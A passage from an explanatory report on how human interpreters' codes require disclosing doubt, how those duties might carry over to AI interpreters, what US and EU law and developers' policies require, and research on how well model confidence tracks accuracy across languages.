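Standard 4.3 matters most for less common languages. Hospitals sometimes ask an interpreter to work in a language that seems "close enough", such as Spanish for a patient who speaks Quechua or a Mayan language. Those languages are unrelated to Spanish and have little in common with it beyond being spoken in the same part of the world. The interpreter should say that the patient needs someone who speaks the right language. If the patient has a preferred language and nobody who speaks it is immediately available, she offers to do her best until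 someone is. If the language is right but the regional variety is unfamiliar, she asks whether a more skilled colleague is available, and if not, warns everyone that she may have to ask for clarification more often.

NCIHC's 2005 standards seem to be the current ones, since the council had apparently not adopted the revision by early December 2026. In July, the *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* was still labelled a draft, with the feedback period over and a final version to come. Earlier in the year, the council's website still listed the 2004 code and the 2005 standards. The programme for its September congress included a session on the revised code, but on December 3 its home page carried other news and nothing about a new code.

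### In asylum interviews

Asylum applicants can rarely document what happened to them, so their spoken account is usually the sole basis for the decision, according to the *Handbook for Interpreters in Asylum Procedures* (2022), which Pöllabauer edited with the Austrian office of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Under UNHCR's own procedures, the officer shares responsibility for the interpreter's competence and must make sure the interpreter is fluent in the applicant's language and dialect. But an officer who speaks neither will depend largely on what the applicant and the interpreter tell her.

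The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) summarises its advice in a poster, *Ten Essential Rules for Interpretation in the Asylum Procedure*. Interpreters must "flag any obstacle to full understanding by all parties", tell participants when they need repetition, clarification or a break, and let the interviewer run the interview. The poster accompanies the EUAA's *Practical Guide on Interpretation in the Asylum Procedure* (2024), which is not legally binding. The agency wrote the guide with a consultation group of 19 governments, including those of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

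The Home Office's *Interpreter code of conduct and guidance (accessible)*, revised in early 2026, requires British interpreters to confirm the language and dialect at the start of an interview and raise any discrepancy immediately. For other issues, they should approach the officer discreetly and, where possible, ask to speak privately. Both must avoid discussing issues in front of the claimant. The code's examples are mostly practical, such as bad audio, an overrunning interview or the interpreter's health. Privacy makes sense for some of these, but if the interpreter and officer discussed bad audio privately, the claimant might never learn that the interpreter had missed part of her answer.

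### An interruption, step by step

The same woman might instead have a human interpreter in the room when she tells a police officer about the soldiers and a passing lorry drowns out "uncle".

The interpreter begins with what she heard clearly, speaking in the first person and keeping the witness's own doubt: "Two soldiers came to the house. I think one was called Dawit." Then she speaks for herself, telling the officer in English, "The interpreter did not hear who let them in, and will ask the witness to repeat it." She says the same in Tigrinya, because the witness might otherwise think that the question came from the officer and that he doubted her story.

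Then the interpreter asks who let the soldiers in, rather than "Was it your uncle?", because a nervous witness might agree with any suggestion. Once the witness has answered, the interpreter returns to the first person: "My uncle let them in." The interruption takes perhaps fifteen seconds. The officer knows why there was a pause, and he has no reason to think the witness was unsure about her uncle.

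If repetition doesn't help because the woman has used a dialect word the interpreter doesn't know, the interpreter says so and asks her to explain the relationship. If the interpreter realises ten minutes later that the word meant "cousin", she corrects herself. NCIHC's draft suggests opening with "The interpreter made a mistake." In court, the interpreter would generally ask the judge's permission before explaining a language problem.

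Washington's interpreters refer to themselves in the third person, as she does here. The sample sentence in the 2005 medical standards begins "I, the interpreter". Both forms make clear who is speaking, but the third person is safer if someone hears only part of the sentence or reads it later in a transcript.

### How often interpreters make mistakes and speak up

Human interpreters make mistakes too, in about one rendering in twenty in the study by Feinberg and colleagues. But they were working from recordings, so they couldn't ask the doctor to repeat or explain something, which is the main remedy their codes give them. They might have done better in a quiet room with a patient doctor, but perhaps not in a busy emergency department with a doctor who resented interruptions.

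Nobody recorded whether the interpreters had doubts about the renderings they got wrong. An interpreter with doubts could have flagged them in a real appointment, but one who confidently misunderstood would have had nothing to flag. The federal code has the same gap, since its duty to correct covers errors that the interpreter discovers. Even a conscientious interpreter can therefore leave a confident mistake uncorrected, and a machine's confidence threshold misses such mistakes too.

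There is much less evidence about how often interpreters say they are unsure. The codes require them to, but don't include figures on how many comply. To find out, researchers would have to record live interviews, have someone else check the translations, and count how many of the errors the interpreter had flagged.

Interpreters may speak up less than they should. Nevada's commentary tells them to "feel no compunction" about admitting difficulties, which suggests that some do. Yet it also asks them to be as unobtrusive as possible, and describes withdrawing from a case after it has begun as a waste of scarce public resources. That remark is meant to encourage interpreters to be honest about their qualifications at the outset, but one who starts to struggle on the second day of a trial could easily take it as a reason to keep quiet.

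Home Office interpreters may ask for a comfort break but "should not interrupt the flow" of an interview, and they have to stay until the end even if it overruns. They are freelancers, and most are probably also thinking about their next booking. An interpreter who admits that she can't follow the claimant's dialect may lose the rest of the day's work, but if she carries on she may get paid, and nobody in the room will know that she had trouble understanding.

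In the UNHCR handbook's chapter on training interpreters through role play, Mira Kadrić writes that the official controls the interview, but a desperate applicant can also put pressure on the interpreter. The exercises cast both as the interpreter's "oppressors", who will not change, so that trainees can practise different ways of responding. The handbook takes its motto from an asylum interpreter: "It is a fiction that I am neutral and invisible." It also notes that many countries use asylum interpreters with no specific training for the work. Some of them may not realise that they are allowed to stop an official.

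This evidence is indirect, and we can't use it to estimate how often human interpreters flag their errors. But it is enough to show that the codes poorly describe what interpreters do. An AI interpreter that flagged half of its serious errors would fall far short of the codes' standard, and we don't know whether it would do worse than the average human interpreter.

### Which duties a machine can take on

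The duty to ask for clarification is the easiest one to transfer from human interpreters to AI. An AI interpreter doesn't need to take an oath to ask a speaker to repeat a word, slow down or spell the name of a drug, and it doesn't feel embarrassed about interrupting a consultant.

A system that translates badly into a low-resource language such as Tigrinya may also translate its own requests for clarification badly, and so confuse the patient further. But an interpreter's interruptions are fairly repetitive, so developers could have professional translators write and record a few dozen of them in each language, such as "The interpreter did not hear the last sentence. Please say it again." The system would need to compose a new question only for unusual problems, such as not knowing which uncle someone means.

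The duty to inform everyone applies equally to AI interpreters, but a developer could easily neglect it. A human interpreter naturally tells both sides because she speaks both languages. A machine's warning may appear only in English, on a screen facing the doctor, whose employer bought the product. Such a warning would satisfy the federal canon, under which interpreters report to the judicial authority, but not the Washington rule or the medical standards. The patient has at least as much reason to know as the doctor, because she can rephrase, point to where it hurts, or refuse to sign anything until a human interpreter arrives.

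The canon's phrase "any reservation" is harder to apply to a machine. A human interpreter doesn't report every doubt, whatever the canon says, because she usually dismisses the trivial ones before she notices them. A translation model gives some probability to alternatives for practically every word, so it would interrupt constantly if it followed the rule literally. Even if it stopped at only one utterance in ten, a consultation of 200 utterances would have 20 interruptions. Someone has to choose a threshold, and ideally it would depend on the stakes as well as the probability, so that the system asked about a slightly doubtful dose but not about a doubtful greeting.

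Interpreters must also disclose whether they are competent for the whole assignment. An interpreter knows that she doesn't speak Quechua and can describe her training and certificates. Software can't report its competence in a language unless someone has tested it in that language and given it the results. The developer therefore has to take on this duty by publishing accuracy for each language and dialect, and the hospital has to read what the developer publishes. Google Translate's treatment of Dari as Persian is an example of the "close enough" problem. A human interpreter from Tehran could have said after two minutes that she was struggling with the applicant's Dari. A product with one setting for both would need a separate program to recognise the dialect before it could give that warning.

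An AI interpreter could adopt Washington's "cannot guarantee" statement now, because the statement depends on the conditions of the work and doesn't require a reliable measure of the system's own confidence. The system would only have to state that no qualified person had checked the rendering, and keep that statement with the record. But court interpreters rarely make the statement, which is partly why a judge would notice it. If an AI interpreter made the statement at every appointment, it would still help a lawyer who reviewed the file months later, but it wouldn't help a doctor decide which of the patient's answers to ask about again.

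It is less clear how much of the interpreter's judgement can transfer to an AI. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes the revision as "not a list of rigid rules to be blindly obeyed" and asks interpreters to choose the action most likely to have the best outcome in the circumstances. To ask about "comfort measures only", an interpreter has to notice that the family may be about to misunderstand an end-of-life decision. A current language model could probably notice that too, if it had the whole conversation rather than one sentence at a time. But the more discretion the model has over when to correct a mistake, the harder it is to tell whether it chose to stay silent or missed the mistake. For a system whose judgement in Tigrinya nobody has tested, the 2005 practice of correcting mistakes as soon as possible seems safer.

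Human interpreters, unlike machines, have something to lose. Federal court interpreters take an oath and become officers of the court. Nevada can remove interpreters from its list for breaking the code, and the Home Office can discipline them or stop using them. A machine can't be shamed or removed from a list in this way, so one might conclude that it can't have a meaningful duty to disclose doubt.

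That may be right about the machine, but it doesn't settle whether the machine should disclose its uncertainty. Interpreters tell a doctor that a word was unclear so that she can do something about it, and she can do the same when the interpreter is a program. The oath and the licence also give her a reason to trust an interpreter who flags nothing. For a machine, testing is the best candidate to replace them. Researchers can play the same system thousands of recorded utterances and count how many of its errors it flags, which nobody could do with a human interpreter. They would have to repeat the test for each language and after each update.

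The companies that make the systems and the hospitals that use them can still face consequences. Companies already have reputations to protect, but this doesn't reliably make them candid. A product that flags uncertain translations will look worse in a sales demonstration than a rival that makes the same mistakes without flagging them. Freelance interpreters who can't quite follow a dialect face much the same problem, and their profession addressed it, at least on paper, by requiring all interpreters to disclose such difficulties.

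## What laws and developers' rules require

Suppose a hospital uses an AI interpreter to tell a Tigrinya-speaking patient how much of a new medicine to take. A law could require the hospital to tell her that a machine is interpreting. It could require a qualified person to check the instructions, or forbid the hospital from using the machine for prescriptions. Or it could require the machine to warn her that the doctor may have said either fifteen milligrams or fifty.

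These four duties are easy to confuse, but meeting one does little to meet the others. A notice that a machine is interpreting applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help the patient decide which one to ask about again. Human review can catch errors that the system rated as high-confidence, but it requires someone who knows both languages. A ban helps only if the hospital has another interpreter to call. The duty to disclose doubt about a particular translation is the only one that depends on the system's ability to detect, at least roughly, when it is wrong.

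The main laws that apply to AI interpreting in the United States and Europe mostly require notice or human review, and occasionally prohibit a use. None clearly requires a system to disclose doubt about a particular translation. The closest requirement is in the instructions AI developers write for their own models, which are not law.

### Human review in American health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all American hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the regulations, and its 2024 version was the first to address machine translation. The clause on machine translation is 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), under *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations.

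Under that clause, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source is complex, non-literal or technical. A surgery consent form easily qualifies, but directions to the car park probably don't. In *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, an analysis for the law firm Sheppard Mullin, Nguyen (2026) concludes that many healthcare documents meet at least one of these conditions, so translating them by AI without human review might break the rule.

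The system's confidence doesn't affect whether a translation must be reviewed. A consent form needs review even if the system is 99% confident and well calibrated, while a routine appointment reminder may not need it even if the translation is doubtful. The reviewer must also have demonstrated that she can write and understand both languages, so a receptionist who only says she knows Tigrinya doesn't qualify.

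### Whether the rule reaches live speech

HHS seems to have had documents in mind, since the clause refers to "the underlying text" and "source documents or materials". eCFR's *Definitions* describes machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio input or output. An AI interpreter built as a chain of programs fits that description because it translates a transcript. A single speech-to-speech model may not, although a doctor might notice no difference between the two.

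The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, wrote in the explanation it published alongside the rule in 2024 that the definition covers speech as well as writing. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) read it the same way in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, a guide from the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group. Nguyen, however, finds that the federal framework neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes AI. The office's explanation is good evidence of what HHS meant, but a court could give more weight to the words "text-based", particularly if the product never produced any text.

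Even on the broad reading, it's hard to see how a hospital would comply during a conversation. A translator who approved each sentence before the patient heard it would have to listen to the doctor and check the Tigrinya, so she could just as well interpret the conversation herself. If she reviewed the conversation afterwards, the patient might already have acted on a mistake.

HHS accepts later review of machine translation in emergencies. In its example, an ambulance technician who has no other way to talk to a patient may reasonably use machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter, but a human translator must check the output as soon as practicable. If the app had turned "I'm allergic to penicillin" into "I take penicillin", the translator might catch the error before the hospital gave the patient penicillin. But the translator would need a record of what both people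 said, and the clause doesn't require the app to keep one.

The same regulation also requires hospitals to offer a *qualified interpreter* when a patient needs interpretation, which may matter more for live interpreting. A qualified interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages, interpret accurately and impartially without omissions, and follow the profession's ethics, including confidentiality. A company could argue that its software has demonstrated proficiency in tests, but it would have more trouble arguing that software follows a code of ethics. The definition's wording ("an interpreter who") also suggests a person.

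The hospital has to offer a human interpreter, but the patient doesn't have to accept. A hospital that offers a human and lets the patient choose the AI is in a stronger legal position than one that offers only the AI, though it might still need a translator to review the AI's output. But the patient can't make an informed choice if nobody has told her that the app is much worse in Tigrinya than in Spanish, and she may choose it because it's quicker.

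### A warning for the wrong conversations

While HHS was drafting the rule, some commenters asked it to make hospitals tell patients whenever a machine had done the translation. HHS did not add this requirement, but it recommended that patients be warned that a machine translation "may contain errors" where the rule doesn't require human review. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a non-binding letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to hospitals and other providers, repeats this advice.

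HHS recommends a warning for a routine appointment reminder but not for a conversation with a patient in an ambulance, where a mistake matters more and nobody will check the conversation until later. HHS presumably thought of review as a substitute for warning. That makes sense for discharge instructions that a translator corrects before the patient takes them home, but a review can't replace a warning if it comes after the patient has answered the question about allergies.

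In either case, the warning concerns the whole translation, so a hospital could follow the advice by printing the same sentence on every sheet.

### Enforcement in 2026

The review requirement is still law. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, and a June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest remained in force. President Trump's March 2025 order making English the official language revoked an earlier order on language access. But *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, explains that an executive order can't overturn Section 1557 or its regulations.

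HHS has not publicly withdrawn its December 2024 letter on language access. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026) lists several earlier documents that the office has withdrawn, and the letter isn't among them.

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) has the most detailed evidence on whether these laws are enforced. The HHS civil rights office had a backlog of 6,532 cases at the end of fiscal year 2024 and 13,274 by May 2025, after a sharp fall in the number of investigators. Even before those cuts, 91 investigators covered more than 6,000 hospitals and 55 statutes, according to a 2024 press report that the commission cites. HHS did not answer the commission's questions, so the commission could not establish how many complaints concerned language.

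A Spanish-speaking woman in Philadelphia complained to HHS that her kidney specialist's office had not given her an interpreter, so she had to rely on Google Translate to understand the staff. When she had heard nothing after about seven months, her lawyer, Chi-Ser Tran, followed up. Several months later, HHS closed the case because the practice had shut down.

HHS has also narrowed its enforcement of Title VI, the older civil rights law that covers everyone who receives federal funds. In July 2026, it ended liability for policies that put one group at a disadvantage without any intent to discriminate, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The announcement concerns the Title VI regulations, not Section 1557, which contains the translation clause, so the duty to review formally remains. But a hospital that uses a poor AI interpreter for Tigrinya is usually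 trying to save time or money, not to discriminate, so HHS would probably pursue few language cases if it looked mainly for intentional discrimination there too.

The office still acts on failures of communication. In September the HHS Office for Civil Rights (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over its emergency care of a deaf patient. But that was a disability case, and there appears to be no public case of the office penalising a hospital for unreviewed machine translation. Private lawsuits may be a greater risk to hospitals. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a study that identified 35 malpractice and negligence cases linked to failures to provide language assistance.

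### State laws, courts and immigration papers

Nguyen reports that Texas requires providers to disclose the use of AI in healthcare services or treatment. California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on AI communications unless a human has reviewed them. In audio, the disclaimer must be spoken at the beginning and the end, and a doctor could play it in Tigrinya.

The Californian law doesn't fit interpreting well, because the legislature was mainly concerned with messages that AI writes for patients. The law exempts messages that a licensed healthcare provider has read and reviewed, and doesn't require the provider to know the language. An English-speaking doctor who looked over a Tigrinya translation without understanding it could arguably remove the disclaimer.

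Another Californian bill, AB 1242, would come closer to a ban by excluding AI without human review from the definitions of "qualified interpreter" and "qualified translator". A hospital required to provide either could not rely on software alone. The bill was pending in the state Senate in May 2026.

Courts have begun to regulate AI in general. California's Rule of Court 10.430, adopted in 2025, applies to courts that let their staff use generative AI for work other than judging cases. Staff must take reasonable steps to verify the output, and the court must disclose its use of AI when it gives the public a written, visual or audio work that consists entirely of AI output. The disclosure requirement could cover a machine-translated leaflet about jury service. It is doubtful whether live AI interpreting counts as an "audio work", and a clerk who speaks no Tigrinya can do little to verify it.

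The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, an American group chaired by Bill Rivers, has written voluntary guidance for buyers and sellers of AI interpreting. Its principles include openness about the AI's quality and accountability for errors. A company could meet the openness principle by publishing its AI's accuracy in each language, without telling users when a particular translation is uncertain.

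Immigration authorities rely on a person's signature to vouch for a translation. Under US regulations, anyone who submits a foreign-language document to the immigration service must attach a full English translation, and the translator must certify that it is complete and accurate and that she is competent to translate. For many supporting documents, the UK's immigration rules also require the translator to confirm accuracy and give a name and contact details. A machine can't sign such a certificate, and a person who signed for a machine translation she couldn't read would be certifying its accuracy without being able to check it.

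If the Afghan woman whose "I" became "we" filed her statement under these rules, someone should have certified the translation. But a careless or dishonest signer can completely hide the use of machine translation, and the judge then has less reason to check the original than if there were no certificate. A duty to name the software would address that. The rules cover only documents, so they don't help an applicant whose interpreter mishears her in an interview.

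Federal guidance on language access has been reduced. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its 2011 guidance for organisations it funds, according to *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026), published by AILA, an association of immigration lawyers. The Department of Agriculture, which oversees food benefits, told the Commission on Civil Rights in 2025 that agencies could use available technologies "to bridge gaps where appropriate". It had paused its reviews of states' language access plans. The commission recommends quality controls for machine translation and AI, but doesn't call for warnings about uncertain passages.

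### Translation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping officials examine asylum applications and assess evidence, and helping judges research and interpret facts and law (in the sense of working out their meaning, not translating). The list doesn't name language interpreting, so whether an interpreting system counts as high-risk depends on how closely it is connected with the decision.

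The Act also exempts systems that only do preparatory work, on the grounds that their output has very little influence on the assessment that follows. Recital 53, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, gives "AI systems used for translation of initial documents" as an example.

This is plausible for a machine translation that helps a clerk send a letter to the right department. It is much less plausible for an asylum interview, where the official may base the whole decision on the interpreter's translation. Recital 53 refers to initial documents, so authorities shouldn't assume that it exempts a live interpreter. A company trying to avoid the high-risk rules would probably cite it anyway.

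If an AI interpreter counted as high-risk, its developer would have to give the authority instructions that state how accurate the system is, and design it so that people could oversee it properly. The authority would have to assign competent people to oversee it. These duties could lead the developer to build in warnings about doubtful translations, since an official who speaks no Tigrinya can hardly oversee the system without them. But the Act leaves that choice to the developer. A table of average accuracy by language might satisfy the instructions requirement, though it wouldn't show officials which translations were wrong.

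Article 50 also requires developers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system, high-risk or not, know that it is one, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act originally set the same date for its duties on listed high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### What developers ask of their models

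AI companies also write rules for their models' behavior, and some cover uncertainty about particular answers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, tells its models to express uncertainty when it matters, especially when a wrong answer could do serious harm. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

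OpenAI's ranking works well for a question like "What is the usual dose?" It is harder to apply to interpreting, because the model isn't speaking for itself. Anthropic's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, meaning claims that Claude itself puts forward as true. When Claude translates "My uncle let them in", it implies that the woman said this, not that the uncle let anyone in. The rules most naturally apply to that implied claim, so Claude would state any doubt about it separately, as a human interpreter should. Neither document sets out a procedure for live interpreting, so the model has to work one out or the company that builds the product has to provide one.

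A developer may instruct the model to return only the translation. This makes practical sense when a program reads the output aloud, since an added note on Tigrinya kinship terms, for example, might interrupt an examination. But the instruction also stops the model from reporting that it didn't recognise a word. Neither company's rules prevent the developer from adding a separate on-screen field where the model can flag uncertainty.

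The terms for commercial use are closer to the laws. Anthropic's usage policy requires businesses that use Claude for advice or decisions in fields such as health and law to have a qualified professional review the output, and to disclose that they are using AI. A hospital could argue that interpreting is neither advice nor a decision. OpenAI's terms instruct users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. The notice Google provides for sites using its translation service disclaims any warranty of accuracy or reliability.

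Such notices protect the company more than the patient, who may never see them because the hospital accepted the terms when it bought the product.

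## How well confidence tracks accuracy in different languages

A warning that a particular translation may be wrong is only as reliable as the confidence estimate it is based on, and that estimate may be less reliable in some languages than in others.

Research that compares languages mostly uses classification and question answering, where a model picks an option from a list or gives a short answer. These answers are much easier to mark right or wrong than translations. The results are relevant because an interpreter also has to understand the less common language, but they don't show how well confidence tracks accuracy when a model has to produce Tigrinya. Only a few studies have measured calibration on translation, and they cover languages with plenty of data.

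### Expected calibration error

In a calibrated system, 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure how far a system falls short of this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the outputs into bins of similar confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

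ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, and N is the total number of outputs.

Suppose an AI interpreter produces 100 renderings. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 22 of those (55%) are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. Weighting these gaps by each group's share of the renderings gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

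ECE does not measure the direction of the error. If 26 of the 40 doubtful renderings had been right (65%), the system would have been too cautious about them, but the ECE would still be 0.08. Researchers therefore often also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Overconfidence is 0.08 in the original example and 0.04 in the altered one.

### Ranking, thresholds and coverage

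A system can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for warnings. If it is right 70% of the time and gives every rendering a confidence of 0.7, its ECE is zero, but a doctor can't tell which 30% to ask about again.

For that, the right renderings need higher confidence than the wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right rendering has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The 70 right and 30 wrong renderings in the example above make 2,100 pairs. The right one has higher confidence in 864 pairs and ties in 972, so the AUROC is (864 + 972/2) / 2,100, or about 0.64.

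The developer could easily repair calibration in this example by relabelling 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.6 as 0.55, which would reduce the ECE to zero. The AUROC would still be 0.64, because relabelling doesn't change how the renderings rank.

*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) compared ways of predicting whether a language model had answered a factual question correctly. A baseline that guessed at random, at a rate based on the model's overall accuracy, had an ECE of only 0.04 but an AUROC of 0.50. A predictor that did distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 in French, had a worse ECE of 0.12.

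A developer turns confidence into warnings by setting a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the example system would let 60 renderings through and flag 40, so its coverage would be 60%. Users would get no warning about the 12 wrong renderings among the 60. Of the 40 flagged renderings, 22 would be right, so more than half of the warnings would be false alarms. Raising the threshold can reduce missed errors but adds false alarms, and only a better ranking of renderings by confidence can reduce both.

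### An English threshold in thirteen other languages

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested whether a probability threshold chosen in English still works in other languages. The study used 25 of the top 27 openly available models on the Decision Index, a leaderboard for decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option in a question. Other software can then act on the top option if its probability is high enough. The tasks included reading comprehension, school subjects, working out what a user wants and spotting harmful requests. The researchers compared languages only on versions of the same questions, so the results don't depend on one language having harder ones.

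All 25 models were less accurate in each of the 13 other languages than in English. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points but confidence fell by only 1.8, so the models became more overconfident. In English, they had been overconfident by only 0.4 points on average.

For each model, Du and colleagues then found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, and applied it to the other languages. They also calculated what each language's coverage (the share of answers accepted) would be if it had its own threshold, set to bring accuracy back to 95%.

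| Language | Change in accuracy from English (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers, English threshold | Coverage if accepted answers must be 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 95% | 85% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% | 79% |
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.4% | 78% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% | 72% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% | 71% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% | 67% |
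| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% | 62% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% | 60% |

In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%. A Tamil speaker could not notice this, because the software would accept those answers just as it does in English.

The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was worse in some tasks than others. In reasoning tasks, both fell by 1.4 points. When the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by 9.8 points and confidence by 4.0. They could identify the topic of a text about as well in other languages as in English. But interpreting requires more than identifying the topic. A doctor usually knows that the patient is talking about chest pain and needs to know whether he has it now, had it last week or never had it.

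### Right answers below the threshold

A confidence threshold can also hold back correct answers. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, measured how often this happens in three commercial products, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. They sent each product 1,000 requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant, in 51 languages, and asked it to choose which of 59 things the user wanted. They set the threshold at 0.9 and specified their main analysis before sending the requests.

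For one request, "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option in all three languages, with confidence of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. Only the English answer cleared the threshold.

Yao and colleagues found that when a product got a request right in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold for acceptance more often. The average gap was 11.2 percentage points for OpenAI's product, 11.7 for Microsoft's and 8.6 for Perplexity's, and English had the advantage over every other language in all three. Across all requests, OpenAI's product accepted 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. No product had an error rate above 8.2% among accepted answers in any language.

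Expected calibration error did not reveal this in OpenAI's product. It was 4.0% in English and ranged from 2.2% to 5.7% across all the languages, with no statistically detectable difference from English. If a model is less accurate in Javanese than in English and its confidence is correspondingly lower, it is well calibrated in both languages, even though Javanese speakers get far fewer automatic answers.

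Lower accuracy explains only part of the difference. When Yao and colleagues reweighted the results as if 75% of the answers in every language were right, English still had 6.9 to 9.0 points more coverage than the average of the other languages.

In an interpreter, a correct answer with confidence below the threshold would be a false alarm. The share of requests that would produce false alarms is the overall accuracy minus the share of requests with accepted, correct answers. For OpenAI's product, this is 22% in English (0.78 − 0.59 × 0.949) and 32% in Swahili.

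### Test sentences that a machine translated

Nearly all the requests in that test were translations from English, so awkward translation alone might have made the products less confident in the other languages. Yao and colleagues checked this with 622 requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages and people then translated into English. The English versions still cleared the threshold more often, by 25.0 to 33.4 points among requests a product got right in both versions. OpenAI's product accepted 41% of the originals and 75% of the translations. Awkward translation can't explain this gap, but the requests and languages were different from those in the main test, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the larger gap there.

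Du and colleagues found that translated test questions can hide part of the problem. They gave 25 models the same questions in two versions, one translated by humans and one by a language model. Average accuracy was higher on the machine translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, with a statistically clear difference in 12. In a Tamil reading test, the models got 83.5% right on the human translation and 92.6% on the machine translation, compared with 98.8% in English. They were overconfident by 3.9 points on the human translation but only 0.6 on the machine translation.

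Du and colleagues suggest that machine-translated questions are easier for models because they stay closer to the English original. A language model had translated 21% of the non-English questions in their main comparison, so the average loss of 3.5 points is probably too low. The loss was 4.1 points on questions that people had translated or originally written.

A company that tested its Tigrinya interpreter on sentences machine-translated from English would probably overestimate the system's accuracy and calibration, because patients speak untranslated Tigrinya, with idioms, dialect words and unfinished sentences.

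### Too confident and not confident enough

Du and colleagues' models were too confident in languages other than English, while the products Yao and colleagues tested withheld too many correct answers. The same system can have both problems, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a system accepts only answers whose confidence is above a set threshold. It answers 100 questions in English and gets 90 right, and it accepts 80 of the right answers and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. In Tamil it gets only 80 right, and with the same threshold it accepts 64 of the right answers and 7 of the 20 wrong ones. Its confidence in right answers is considerably lower in Tamil, so it accepts 80% of them instead of 89%, but its confidence in wrong answers is hardly different. Almost 10% of the answers it accepts in Tamil are wrong, compared with just under 5% in English.

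Du and colleagues found that confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones less reliably in other languages than in English. The average AUROC fell from 0.889 in English to 0.867 in the other languages. In Tamil it was 0.853, compared with 0.895 for the same questions in English.

Both problems appear to some degree in each study. In Du and colleagues' data, the English threshold accepted about 80% of answers in Tamil, compared with 86% in English. In Yao and colleagues' main test, 7% to 8% of accepted answers were wrong in the worst languages, compared with 4% to 5% in English. When they had OpenAI's product judge whether one sentence follows from another, the error rate among accepted answers was highest in Urdu, at 29%. Whether the bigger problem is fewer accepted answers or more errors among them seems to depend largely on the task.

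In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI, on the sentiment and emotion of sentences in regional languages of Indonesia, such as Buginese and Madurese. Jev's ECE was lower than in Indonesian, the national language, in two datasets and about the same in the third, although they had predicted it would be higher. Its confidence had fallen by roughly as much as its accuracy. But in all three datasets its confidence was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so withholding answers below a confidence threshold removed fewer errors per answer withheld.

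Stronger models may do better. On some of the same sentences, the stated confidence of the more capable Claude and GPT models tracked accuracy well, though partly because these models made fewer errors.

### Adjusting confidence for each language

The standard repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling. Before a model gives probabilities, it computes a raw score z for each option. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, the temperature T, before converting the scores:

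probability of option i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

If two options score 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 2. It ranks first at both temperatures, so accuracy doesn't change.

When Du and colleagues used 500 marked answers to choose a temperature for each language, the average expected calibration error (ECE) outside English fell from 4.1% to 2.9%. With only 50 marked answers, the error didn't improve. The temperature that suited English overcorrected in other languages, where models went from 2.7 points overconfident to 2.1 points underconfident. For two of the 25 models, no single temperature helped.

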